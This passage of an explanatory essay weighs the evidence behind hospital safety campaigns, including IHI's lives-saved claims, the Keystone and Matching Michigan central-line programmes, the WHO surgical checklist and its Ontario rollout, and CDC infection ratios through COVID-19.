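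The figure also looks too large next to other estimates. *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors caused at most 98,000 deaths a year. At that rate, hospitals with 80 percent of the country's discharges would have had about 118,000 such deaths over 18 months, fewer than the campaign claimed to have prevented. The comparison is not exact, because better heart attack care also saves people whom no error would have killed. But many of the campaign's hospitals had signed up for only one or two measures, which makes such a large total seem unlikely. Hospitals in North Carolina joined at an unusually high rate, but the record reviews there found no clear fall in harm.

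Missing data affected the estimate less than the case-mix adjustment did. Wachter and Pronovost calculated that 3,000 hospitals could have sent 54,000 monthly reports over the campaign. IHI had received 39,196, so about 27 percent of the data were projections. Berwick and colleagues replied that the total would still have been 114,400 if the hospitals that sent nothing had not improved at all. That is about 7,900 fewer lives saved, compared with 89,000 fewer without the case-mix adjustment.

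The two sides also argued over whether hospitals could be trusted to count their own deaths. Berwick and colleagues cited a Joint Commission study that found 94.2 percent agreement on patients' discharge status and no sign of manipulation. Wachter and Pronovost replied that they had not accused anyone of cheating, and that honest people who believe in a programme can produce biased figures without noticing. IHI's slogan was "Some is not a number. Soon is not a time." Wachter and Pronovost suggested that a more accurate count of lives saved would have been "some", or perhaps "we simply do not know".

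### What the death rate could reveal

*How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* tested the campaign against national death rates, which were 2.13 per 100 discharges in 2004, 2.09 in 2005 and 2.04 in 2006. The rate had been falling at about the same pace for a decade, and the article concludes that the campaign probably had no effect on the trend. If the campaign had prevented 122,300 deaths and nothing else had changed, the rate would have dropped by about a quarter of a percentage point, as much as it had fallen in the previous four years.

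This rules out a large effect, unless patients suddenly became much sicker, but not a small, useful one. If the six measures saved 10,000 people, that would be about 1 percent of the deaths in those hospitals over the period, which is too small to detect in a national rate that varies by more than that between years. The rate rose from 1.94 in 2007 to 2.03 in 2008, for example. The critics can show that IHI did not demonstrate a benefit, but not that there was none.

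Comparing deaths before and after a programme's launch can show that fewer patients died than would have at the old rate, but, as with the Partnership for Patients, it can't separate the programme's effect from those of other efforts at the time. For example, CMS was already publishing hospitals' results, and Schoenbaum, an executive at the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, reported in July 2006 that a Massachusetts insurer had given every acute care hospital in the state $35,000 for safety work in line with the campaign. The comparison also can't show which measure helped. IHI might have learned more from its own records by comparing hospitals that took on all six measures with hospitals that took on one, or by following deaths in each hospital for several years before it joined. Even those comparisons would have been imperfect, because keener hospitals would probably have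 done more of everything.

Total deaths are also a poor guide to preventable ones, because most patients who die in hospital would have died even with perfect care. *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality* (Girling, Hofer and colleagues, 2012) used a model to estimate how much of the difference between hospitals' adjusted death rates comes from preventable deaths, and concluded that the rates are a poor measure of them. A patient who leaves hospital alive also counts as saved even if he dies at home the following week. *Remembering the 100,000 Lives Campaign* (2016), a hostile editorial in the lung and intensive care journal SWJPCC, raises the same objection that Clement McDonald made to the 1999 death count, that many such patients were already dying.

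### Rapid response teams

Rapid response teams were the most sharply disputed of the campaign's measures. Ward staff call a team, usually an intensive care nurse and a respiratory therapist, when a patient's breathing, pulse or alertness worsens, without waiting for the heart to stop. The teams are meant for patients like the woman with the morphine overdose.

In June 2005, six months into IHI's campaign, *The Lancet* published the MERIT study, a large randomized trial of rapid response teams. Ken Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce a team or to carry on as before. They counted patients who had a cardiac arrest, died unexpectedly or had an unplanned admission to intensive care. There were 5.3 of these events per 1,000 admissions in the 12 hospitals with teams and 5.9 in the 11 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

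Berwick and colleagues called the trial inconclusive, with good reason. Its designers had expected 30 events per 1,000 admissions, but the rate at the start was only 6.82. If teams prevented a third of events, the difference to detect would have been about 2 per 1,000 instead of the planned 10. Some of the comparison hospitals may also have picked up the idea. Berwick and colleagues added that deaths had fallen at most of the hospitals during the study. That is a weak argument for the teams, since nearly half of the hospitals had none. A before-and-after comparison of only the 12 hospitals with teams could easily have looked like a success.

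They also argued that the burden of proof should be different. Ward reports and common sense suggested that the teams helped, and patients would die if hospitals wrongly rejected them, whereas wrongly adopting them would do far less harm. Wachter and Pronovost thought no evidence could count against this reasoning, because it blames any negative result on a flawed study. They wanted hospitals to experiment with teams while better evidence came in. Including teams among the six measures had put great pressure on hospitals to adopt them, probably at the expense of other work. One article, co-written by an IHI consultant, had suggested that patients could sue hospitals that lacked a team.

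Later reviews partly supported rapid response teams. In 2010 Paul Chan and colleagues pooled 18 studies covering about 1.3 million admissions. Among adults, cardiac arrests outside intensive care were about a third less common with a team, but hospital deaths did not reliably fall. This may be partly because teams also prompt doctors to ask whether dying patients want resuscitation, which reduces the number of arrests but not deaths. A larger review by Ritesh Maharaj and colleagues in 2015 did find lower mortality, by about an eighth in adults. But most of its studies compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced a team, so a falling background death rate could explain some of that benefit.

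### Five million harms and no count

IHI launched a second campaign, the 5 Million Lives Campaign, in December 2006. The name was misleading, because the goal was to protect patients from five million incidents of medical harm over two years (*IHI Launches National Initiative to Reduce Medical Harm in U.S. Hospitals*, Infection Control Today, 2006). The campaign doubled the number of measures to 12, adding targets such as pressure ulcers and staph infections. More than 4,000 hospitals joined.

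Gold's *The 5 Million Lives Campaign* (2008) told Wisconsin doctors to expect the results at IHI's conference in December 2008. But Fierce Healthcare's *Results from "5 Million Lives" campaign still unclear* reported that IHI was having trouble making sense of its data halfway through the campaign. At the conference, McCannon conceded that IHI could not yet say how many incidents of harm hospitals had avoided. Berwick said in *IHI expands its horizons as it plans 'next step' campaign* (2009) that the country still needed to agree on how to measure harm.

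Deaths were much easier to count than injuries. Every hospital knows how many of its patients died, and IHI could ask for the number each month. Finding injuries takes a nurse and a doctor reading charts, and few hospitals had done that before the campaign in a way that others could match. Preventing five million injuries over two years would have meant cutting harm by between 15 and 30 percent, depending on whether the true rate was nearer the 49 harms per 100 admissions that Classen and colleagues found or the 25 found in North Carolina. Even after six years of careful chart review, the North Carolina study could not have ruled out a fall of that size.

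IHI offered local successes instead. Hospital Peer Review's *IHI shares results of 5 Million Lives Campaign* (2008) lists a 42 percent fall in central-line infections in Rhode Island, a 72 percent fall in pressure ulcers in New Jersey and more than 65 hospitals that had gone a year without a case of ventilator pneumonia. Those hospitals were fewer than 2 percent of the total enrolled. A small hospital that averages one case a year has a better than one in three chance of having none in a given year, so some of them may have been lucky. The state figures are more impressive, but nobody reported how the other states had done.

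According to the 2016 editorial, IHI had promised to publish the campaign's results in major medical journals, but none had appeared eight years after the campaign ended.

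## Trials of single safety measures, and what happened when they spread

The 100,000 Lives Campaign asked hospitals to adopt several measures at once and then counted deaths from every cause. Tracking the particular harm a measure targets is a more informative test. Researchers did this for two measures that later spread around the world, a care bundle against central-line infections and a checklist for surgery. Both had striking results in their first large study, but their effects were much harder to show when governments rolled them out.

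### Michigan's intensive care units

Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, cited estimates of 80,000 central-line infections a year in American intensive care units and up to 28,000 deaths. Their project, known as Keystone, invited every Michigan hospital that had an intensive care unit for adults. It asked staff to do five things that the CDC already recommended:

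1. Wash their hands.
2. Use full sterile barriers, such as a gown and large drapes, when inserting a line.
3. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
4. Avoid inserting the line through the groin.
5. Take out lines that the patient no longer needs.

The hard part was getting everyone to do all five steps every time. Units put the supplies on one cart and used a checklist, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. At daily rounds they discussed whether each line could come out. Each team included a senior manager, a doctor, a nurse and an infection-control practitioner, according to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*. Units received their infection counts every month and their infection rates every quarter.

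Keystone also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. When the project began, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 56 stocked it. A purchasing decision like this helps later patients without staff having to remember it.

The study covered 103 units with 85 percent of Michigan's intensive care beds. The average rate was 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a line in place) before the units adopted the practices, and 1.4 between 16 and 18 months afterward. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals, the overall reduction was 66 percent.

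Infections can still occur when the median is zero. A unit with 500 catheter-days in a quarter and a true rate of 1.4 per 1,000 would average 0.7 infections per quarter, so it would have none in about half of all quarters. The gap between the first median and the first average shows that a few units started with very high rates, and those units had the most room to improve.

Keystone had no control group. Pronovost and colleagues wanted to assign starting dates at random, but every team wanted to take part and choose its own date. They also had no infection rates from units outside the project. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before they started, mostly because they started immediately. The missing figures probably don't explain the result, because the 53 units with complete figures showed an even larger fall, of 85 percent. Infection-control staff who did not work in the units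 did the counting, which made biased counts less likely.

Nobody watched doctors insert lines, so the study could not show how often they followed the five practices or which ones mattered. The units were introducing other safety measures at the same time. But the fall in infections was large and grew over 18 months, and a follow-up, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, found that it lasted.

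In 2012 Jill Marsteller and colleagues reported a randomized trial that gave the programme some support. Of 45 American intensive care units, some started the programme at once while the others waited. Infections fell from about 4.5 to 1.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started at once, and from 2.7 to 2.2 in those that waited. The first group began with a higher rate, so its larger fall may be partly due to chance.

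### Matching Michigan

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011, in a programme called Matching Michigan. Its target was Michigan's final rate of 1.4. All 139 acute hospitals with intensive care units agreed to join, and 215 of their 223 units sent in data.

The programme enrolled the units in groups, starting with the north-east of England. Each group attended one training day on counting infections and another, some months later, on preventing them. Units that had not yet had the second day could therefore serve as a comparison for units that had.

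In adult units the rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months, a drop of 60 percent. Without the staggered start, the programme would have appeared to repeat Michigan's result. But each new group of adult units joined with a rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training. Rates did not fall faster after staff attended the second training day. Infections that patients already had when they arrived in intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel with the others.

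The most likely explanation is that English hospitals were already improving. The health department had published guidance on central lines in 2007, many hospitals had switched to chlorhexidine, and hospitals were under strong political pressure to reduce infections of all kinds. Units waiting for their training could also read about the five practices on a public website. If those units adopted the practices early, the comparison would understate the practices' effect.

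*Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnographic study, covered 17 participating units and two that had not joined. Staff in all the units observed, including the two outside the programme, knew the bundle and used it widely. The programme had little impact in 11 of the 17 participating units, where the main or only response was to set up a system to count infections.

Matching Michigan therefore tested two training days and a reporting system in a country that had already adopted much of the bundle. It could not show whether chlorhexidine and sterile drapes prevent infections. Keystone's results were well known by then and may have contributed to the background trend in England.

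Part of the fall may also have come from how units looked for infections. Doctors confirm a bloodstream infection by taking a blood sample and growing bacteria from it. In 17 units that allowed a check of their records, the number of samples ranged from 4.8 to 39.6 per 100 patient-days. A unit that takes an eighth as many samples will find fewer infections, and doctors who trust their new routine may be slower to suspect the line when a patient has a fever. Local staff and outside reviewers agreed on 94 percent of the positive samples, so the weak point was the decision to test. England later built a national surveillance system, partly because detection and reporting had varied so much, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

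### A checklist for surgery

A second simple measure had a similarly striking first result. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist for the World Health Organization (WHO) in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in rural Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). The surgical team pauses three times to go through it aloud. Before anaesthesia, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the team checks that the patient has had antibiotics. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge or instrument is missing.

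Trained data collectors followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The rate of major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent, and the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

Haynes and colleagues also recorded how often teams carried out six of the safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. If the checklist worked by making teams do these steps, complications should have fallen most where the steps became more common.

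| Hospital | All six steps done, before | After | Complications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| **All** | **34.2%** | **56.7%** | **11.0%** | **7.0%** |

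The hospitals' results do not show that pattern. Hospital 1 was already doing all six steps for nearly every patient, yet its complications fell by two fifths. Hospital 5 never did all six for any patient and had by far the largest fall. Better timing of antibiotics is a good explanation for that fall, since the share of its patients who got them on time rose from 30 to 96 percent and its wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Without hospital 5, overall complications would have fallen from about 10 to 7 percent.

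The result at Hospital 1 is harder to explain. The team introductions and briefings may have helped in ways that the six steps do not capture. People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Complications fell by a similar amount whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but every team knew about the study. Without control hospitals, nobody can separate these explanations from chance or a background trend, although the study lasted less than a year, which left little time for a trend.

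### Ontario makes it compulsory

The United Kingdom launched a national checklist programme within weeks of the study. From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery at 101 hospitals in the three months before each introduced its checklist and the three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 operations.

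Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent of patients and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Of 17 types of complication, only unplanned returns to the operating room became significantly less common, while blood clots in the deep veins became more common.

The confidence interval for deaths runs from a fifth fewer to slightly more, which rules out anything like the near halving in the eight hospitals but leaves open whether the checklist helped at all. If the checklist caused the drop of 0.06 percentage points, it prevented roughly 250 deaths a year in Ontario, and it takes a few minutes per operation. But the drop could equally be part of a background trend, since surgical results tend to improve over time.

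The result for complications is less reliable because Urbach and colleagues used administrative data. They found wound infections in about 0.6 percent of patients, while trained data collectors in the 2009 study found them in 2.0 to 5.8 percent at the four hospitals in rich countries. Some of that gap is real, because most Ontario patients had minor operations and went home the same day, but hospital codes also miss a great deal of harm.

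One likely reason for the disappointing result is paper compliance, in which staff record a step without properly doing it. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 percent of operations in the first months and never less than 98 percent after that. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial alongside the study, doubted such figures. At a Dutch hospital that had also made the checklist compulsory, researchers found that teams fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations.

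The 39 percent of patients with a completed checklist had 77 percent lower odds of dying than patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while those with an incomplete checklist did no better than before. Urbach and colleagues thought that much of this difference probably came from which patients had incomplete checklists, rather than from the benefit of completing them. When a patient arrives bleeding to death, the team skips the introductions and starts operating, so the patients most likely to die end up in the incomplete group.

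Supporters of the checklist objected to the Ontario study. A commentary published by Longwoods called the study's methods and conclusions troubling and said that patients might suffer as a result. One of its writers had travelled across Canada helping hospitals introduce the checklist.

Urbach and colleagues accepted that the checklist might do more with better training or monitoring. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals had offered some education, but the province did not require team training. Earlier studies that matched the 2009 result had combined the checklist with extensive training or used longer lists that covered care from admission to discharge.

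Later studies with more intensive support point the same way. *Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals* describes a trial at Haukeland University Hospital in which surgical departments received the checklist in random order, alongside a broader safety programme. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015 that complications in the trial fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, but the overall fall in deaths was too small to be reliable. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell from about 3.4 to 2.8 percent between 2010 and 2013 in 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, and did not fall elsewhere in the state. Those hospitals chose to join and managed to finish, so they may have been improving in other ways too. The Norwegian trial avoids that problem, but it covered only a few departments.

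### Luck in the first result

Even a measure that works will often look better in its first study than in later ones because of regression to the mean. Suppose 100 intensive care units are equally safe and each expects two central-line infections a quarter. By chance, about 14 of them will have four or more in a given quarter, with an average of about 4.5. If those 14 units join a safety programme because of their bad quarter, they will probably average two infections in the next one, a fall of more than half, even if the programme does nothing.

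Regression to the mean cannot explain much of the Keystone result, because Keystone enrolled most of the state's units, not just the worst ones, and the rate kept falling. The WHO also chose its eight hospitals for their locations, not their poor results. But regression to the mean is a serious problem for success stories from single hospitals, which often start a programme after something has gone wrong.

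Selection can also happen when researchers decide whether to publish their results. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. If each hospital had run its own study, the six would have had improvements to report, and the three would probably not have published. Thousands of hospitals have adopted the checklist, so chance alone will have produced large improvements at many of them.

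Measures also change as they spread. The first hospitals to try one are usually keen, and outside experts coach them. Later hospitals may join because a ministry tells them to, and may get less help. Many of them have already adopted the easiest parts.

### Many aims at once

The Safer Patients Initiative shows how hard it is to detect progress when a programme tries to improve a whole hospital. The Health Foundation, a British charity, ran it with help from IHI. In 2011 Amirta Benning and colleagues published an evaluation that compared four UK hospitals in the first phase with 18 others over about 18 months. They surveyed staff, interviewed managers and ward staff, measured how much soap and hand rub the wards used, and reviewed patients' records for errors and adverse events.

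*Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care* reports that only one of 11 measures in the staff survey changed in favour of the participating hospitals, and notes difficulties in putting the programme into practice. Some care also improved in the comparison hospitals, including how well staff monitored acutely ill patients. In a simple before-and-after study, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the programme.

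Keystone had several advantages over a programme like this. It targeted one harm, which every unit could count using the same definition. Earlier research had identified the causes, and the remedy was a short list of actions that one team could carry out. The team saw its results within weeks. The surgical checklist had some of these advantages, such as being short, but it targeted many complications with different causes, and few hospitals counted them reliably. The clearest gain in the 2009 study, the fall in wound infections at hospital 5, came with a single action whose effect researchers already understood.

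Matching Michigan had all of Keystone's advantages except that good practice was already more common when it began, and it had no demonstrable effect beyond the background trend. Patients are more likely to benefit when a harm can be counted and has a known remedy, but a particular programme may not be the cause of the improvement.

### Did incident reports play any part?

The reduction in central-line infections is the best-known success in patient safety, but incident reports had little to do with it. If a doctor inserts a line through the groin without a sterile drape, the nurse sees no injury to report, and the patient may develop a fever three days later, when other staff are on duty. Even if someone reports the infection, investigators cannot tell from one case whether the missing drape, the groin site or the antiseptic caused it, because lines sometimes become infected when staff do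 everything right. Researchers learned which practices mattered by comparing groups of patients who had received different care.

The Keystone teams didn't need reports to find out how often the harm occurred, either, because infection-control staff were already counting infections with a definition from the CDC's surveillance system, which Congress had paid for. Pronovost and colleagues wrote that this made the project possible, and that most other safety problems had nothing similar. The French guideline *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters* links membership of a surveillance network to lower infection rates. The evidence for this link is expert opinion and a few non-randomized studies, so background trends could explain some of it.

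Learning from local failures may still have helped. Keystone units also ran a safety programme that encouraged staff to point out and fix hazards on their own ward, and the study could not separate its effect from that of the five practices. A nurse who has seen colleagues act on such concerns may find it easier to stop a doctor who has forgotten the drape.

A British trial, *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, tested feedback from reports more directly. It randomly assigned 33 wards in five hospitals either to carry on as usual or to collect safety questionnaires and incident reports from patients, which ward staff then used to plan improvements. All the wards stayed in the trial and 86 percent of patients took part. The programme had no significant effect on any outcome after 6 or 12 months. The reports came from patients, not staff, and 33 wards are too few to detect a small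 benefit. The wards that followed the programme most closely improved the most, but they may have been better run from the start.

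## Infection surveillance before, during and after COVID-19

The Michigan units counted their infections with a definition from CDC, and nearly every American hospital now does the same. Hospitals send the counts to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), CDC's system for tracking infections that patients catch during care. Because the counts do not depend on anyone deciding to file an incident report, they can be used to track quarterly national trends. By these counts, central-line infections fell by almost a third between 2015 and 2019, but the whole gain had disappeared by the third quarter of 2020.

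### Observed and predicted infections

CDC writes its definitions so that different hospitals count the same thing. A bloodstream infection with MRSA, a staph bacterium that resists common antibiotics, counts as the hospital's if staff took the blood sample on or after the patient's fourth day there, whether or not the care was poor.

The rules also leave some infections out. According to CDC's *2024 National and State Healthcare-Associated Infections Progress Report*, the surgical figures cover only deep infections that a hospital finds before the patient leaves or when the patient returns to the same hospital, so infections found at a different hospital do not count. CDC also warns that states that audit hospitals' records more thoroughly may find more infections and therefore look worse.

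Raw counts would make large hospitals with many intensive care beds look dangerous, so CDC uses the standardized infection ratio, which divides the number of infections a hospital observed by the number a statistical model predicted. The model starts from national rates in a baseline year, currently 2015, and adjusts for factors such as the type of unit and the number of days patients had catheters. A ratio of 1 means hospitals had as many infections as they would have had at 2015 rates.

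Between April and June 2020, 3,057 hospitals reported 2,963 central-line infections over about 3.36 million catheter-days, according to *The impact of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) on healthcare-associated infections in 2020* (Weiner-Lastinger, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2021).

1. At 2015 rates, the model predicted 3,394.9 infections.
2. The ratio is 2,963 ÷ 3,394.9 = 0.87, or 13 percent fewer infections than predicted.
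3. In the same months of 2019, the same hospitals had a ratio of 0.68.
4. The change is (0.87 − 0.68) ÷ 0.68, a rise of 28 percent.

CDC is moving the baseline year from 2015 to 2022, as its *Which National Baseline Should I Use for SIR Analyses?* (2024) explains. The new baseline changes every ratio, even where infections stay the same. Suppose a hospital has 5 central-line infections in a year, and 2015 rates predict 8. Its ratio is 0.63. If the national rate was 20 percent lower in 2022 than in 2015, the new model predicts 6.4 infections, and the same 5 infections give a ratio of 0.78. For a kind of infection that became more common between the two years, the change would make hospitals look better. A chart that joined old ratios to new ones would therefore show a jump caused by the new baseline, much like the gap between the two scorecard rates for 2014. CDC's latest annual report still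 uses 2015.

### What had improved by 2019

In the second quarter of 2019, hospitals reported 42 percent fewer *C. difficile* infections than expected from 2015 rates, 32 percent fewer central-line infections and 29 percent fewer catheter-related urinary infections. MRSA bloodstream infections were 18 percent below the expected number, and infections after colon surgery were 12 percent below. Infections after abdominal hysterectomy had hardly changed, nor had ventilator-associated events, a category covering several complications in patients on breathing machines.

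Bates, Lee and Mossburg (2025), in *Are We Safer Today?*, report that central-line infections fell by more than 80 percent over the longer period since *To Err Is Human*. They credit a reliable CDC measure, research into causes and remedies, and funding for groups of hospitals to work on the problem together. The measure probably helped, but it cannot have been enough on its own, because CDC also used standard definitions to count ventilator events and surgical infections, and those fell much less.

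These counts also affect what Medicare pays, so hospitals have some reason to look less carefully for infections. That could exaggerate the fall before 2020, but it cannot easily explain the rise that followed.

### Six quarters of reversal

Infection ratios continued to fall in the first quarter of 2020, when the central-line ratio was 12 percent lower than a year earlier and the urinary catheter ratio was 21 percent lower. The table, drawn from Weiner-Lastinger and colleagues, shows how the ratios changed after that.

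| Infection | Ratio, Apr–Jun 2019 | Ratio, Apr–Jun 2020 | Change | Change, Oct–Dec 2019 to Oct–Dec 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central-line | 0.68 | 0.87 | +28% | +47% |
| Ventilator-associated events | 0.98 | 1.31 | +34% | +45% |
| MRSA bloodstream | 0.82 | 0.92 | +12% | +34% |
| Urinary catheter | 0.71 | 0.68 | −4%* | +19% |
| *C. difficile* | 0.58 | 0.52 | −10% | about −5% |
| Colon surgery | 0.88 | 0.87 | −1%* | no significant rise |
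| Abdominal hysterectomy | 0.99 | 0.91 | −8%* | no significant rise |

*Within the range of chance.

In the second year of the pandemic, some hospital infections rose and fell with COVID-19 admissions. *Continued increases in the incidence of healthcare-associated infection (HAI)* (Lastinger, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) reported that in the first quarter of 2021 ventilator events were 51 percent above their 2019 level and MRSA infections 39 percent above it. COVID-19 admissions dropped sharply in the spring, and the central-line ratio fell to 0.78. After the delta variant arrived, the central-line ratio reached 1.04 and the ventilator ratio 1.60 between July and September, both higher than in any quarter since the start of 2019. *C. difficile* infections kept falling throughout, and surgical infections mostly stayed level.

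The early figures probably understate the rise. Medicare let hospitals stop reporting for the first half of 2020, and about one in seven stopped sending central-line data in the second quarter. Patel, Weiner-Lastinger and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on central-line–associated bloodstream infections*, found the largest reporting gap, 48 percent, in the region that includes New York and New Jersey, where the first wave was severe. That region showed no significant increase in infections, but when New Jersey's hospitals resumed reporting in the third quarter, their central-line infection ratio was 59 percent higher than a year before. CDC's comparisons also left out units newly opened for COVID-19 patients.

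### Why infections rose

Some of the increase came from a change in who was in hospital. In the second quarter of 2020, hospitals recorded 15 percent fewer patient-days than a year earlier, and the model predicted 10 percent fewer MRSA infections. Hospitals reported 1 percent more, so the ratio of reported to predicted infections rose by 12 percent. If the people who stayed away were mostly at low risk, the ratio would have risen even with identical care. This explanation works less well later in the year, when hospitals reported 41 percent more MRSA infections in one quarter than in the same quarter of 2019. Central-line infections rose 53 percent in the third quarter from a year earlier, while the predicted number rose only 5 percent.

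Patients also had catheters and ventilators for longer. The ratio adjusts for extra device-days, so it rose by 60 percent between 2019 and the third quarter of 2021 while the number of ventilator events rose to two and a half times its 2019 level. But the model treats ten patients with a line for three days each the same as one patient with a line for thirty days, and their risks may differ. Among intensive care patients with a central-line infection, the median time from insertion to infection grew from 8 days to 10.

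COVID-19 itself caused part of the rise in ventilator events. A patient can be counted as having an event because her breathing gets worse on the ventilator, as it does in severe COVID-19. Lastinger and colleagues cite a study in which most events during the 2020 surges were acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, while most events in 2019 had less severe causes, such as pneumonia. Counting all these events by the same rule made hospitals appear to have harmed patients whom the disease had made worse.

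Central-line infections are harder to blame on the virus, because care of the lines changed. Patel and colleagues list ways in which staff who were trying to limit contact with patients, or were short of equipment, may have raised the risk:

- They washed patients with chlorhexidine less often.
- They cleaned the line's connector and checked the insertion site less often.
- They turned patients face down to help them breathe, which can disturb the dressing over the line.

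The best evidence for this explanation comes from patients who did not have COVID-19. *Healthcare-associated infections in Dutch hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared the rate of catheter bloodstream infections from March to December 2020 with the rate expected from the trend since 2016. The actual rate was 4.0 per 1,000 catheter-days, and the expected rate was 1.4. In intensive care, the rate rose in patients with and without COVID-19, so illness from the virus cannot be the whole cause. Patients without COVID-19 may still have been sicker than usual, because hospitals were keeping beds for people who could not wait.

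Germany had a different result. *No increase of device associated infections in German intensive care units* compared 2020 with 2019 and found that these infections did not rise. A pandemic therefore need not increase device infections, although German units may have been under less strain in that first year than American ones. The same article cites an American study by Meghan Baker and colleagues, which found 60 percent more central-line infections than expected in 148 hospitals between March and September 2020. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Baker, Sands and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that relates infections to surges of COVID-19 cases. Such a design can show that infections rise with caseload, but not why, because every surge brings sicker patients, tired staff and altered routines together.

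A change in testing is also possible. *Pathogens attributed to central-line–associated bloodstream infections in US acute-care hospitals* (Weiner-Lastinger, Haass and colleagues, 2022) found that coagulase-negative staphylococci caused a larger share of central-line infections in 2020 than in 2019. These bacteria live on the skin. Poor line care can let them into the blood, but a hurried nurse can also contaminate a blood sample with them. The network's figures do not include how many samples hospitals took, the same gap that weakened the English counts in Matching Michigan.

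None of these studies separates staff shortages from suspended audits, because the same hospitals had both in the same weeks. *The COVID‐19 infection control response at a large stand‐alone comprehensive cancer center* describes a hospital in Los Angeles County whose infection-control team continued its surveillance and its efforts to reduce infections. The hospital's infection ratio fell from 0.80 to 0.36 for urinary catheters and from 1.33 to 1.13 for *C. difficile*, but rose from 0.87 to 1.02 for central lines. If audits had been the main thing holding infections down, the central-line ratio should not have risen. This is only a hint, because a single cancer hospital has few infections and its patients are unusual.

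### Were the gains fragile?

In February 2022, Fleisher, Schreiber and two other officials from CMS and CDC wrote in *Health Care Safety during the Pandemic and Beyond* that safety had declined so quickly and severely that the health system must already have lacked "a sufficiently resilient safety culture and infrastructure". Overworked clinicians often had no time for safety rounds, audits or error reporting. Harm also increased in skilled nursing facilities, where serious falls rose by 17.4 percent and pressure ulcers by 41.8 percent between the second quarters of 2019 and 2020.

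Their main comparison overstates how much progress was lost at first. They compared a 31 percent fall in central-line infections over five years with a 28 percent rise in the second quarter of 2020, and called the progress "almost totally reversed". But the two percentages have different bases. A ratio that falls from 1 to 0.68 and then rises by 28 percent reaches 0.87, so about two fifths of the improvement remained. By the next quarter, however, the ratio was 1.01, and their description was accurate.

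The pandemic was arguably a poor test of ordinary safety, since a system that fails under extreme strain may still work well in normal conditions. The improvement before 2020 spared patients infections, and infection ratios fell again in the spring of 2021, as soon as the strain on hospitals eased. They would have taken longer to fall if hospitals had permanently lost good habits.

This reply is convincing for the spring of 2020, when hospitals lacked protective equipment and knew little about the disease. It is less convincing for the delta wave, when the central-line ratio rose higher than before even though hospitals had had more than a year to adapt. Germany's experience also suggests that the outcome depended partly on hospitals' spare capacity, which a country chooses in ordinary times.

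Lastinger and colleagues suggest that surgical infections stayed level during the pandemic because operating room routines hardly changed and COVID-19 patients rarely needed those operations. They think urinary infections rose less than others because staff could still prevent them by removing the catheter, even when short of time. Central lines need many small acts of care from busy staff every day they are in place. If this is right, the gains most at risk were the ones that depended on staff having time. But this explanation came after the data, and nobody designed a study to test it.

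### The recovery

The first improvement came between 2021 and 2022 (Healio, 2023). Declines were larger the following year, at 15 percent for central-line infections, 16 percent for MRSA, 13 percent for *C. difficile*, 11 percent for urinary catheter infections and 5 percent for ventilator events (Advisory Board, 2024). By then some infections were below their pre-pandemic levels (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2024). CDC's latest report, which covers 2024, shows further progress in most categories.

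| Infection | Change in ratio, 2023 to 2024 | States and territories better than 2015 | Worse than 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-line | −9% | 46 | 1 |
| Urinary catheter | −10% | 46 | 0 |
| MRSA bloodstream | −7% | 42 | 0 |
| *C. difficile* | −11% | 51 | 0 |
| Colon surgery | −4% | 21 | 1 |
| Ventilator-associated events | −2% | 11 | 24 |
| Abdominal hysterectomy | +8% | 3 | 6 |

The infection rates that had improved before the pandemic improved again after it. Ventilator events and infections after hysterectomy, which had barely declined by 2019, have still improved the least.

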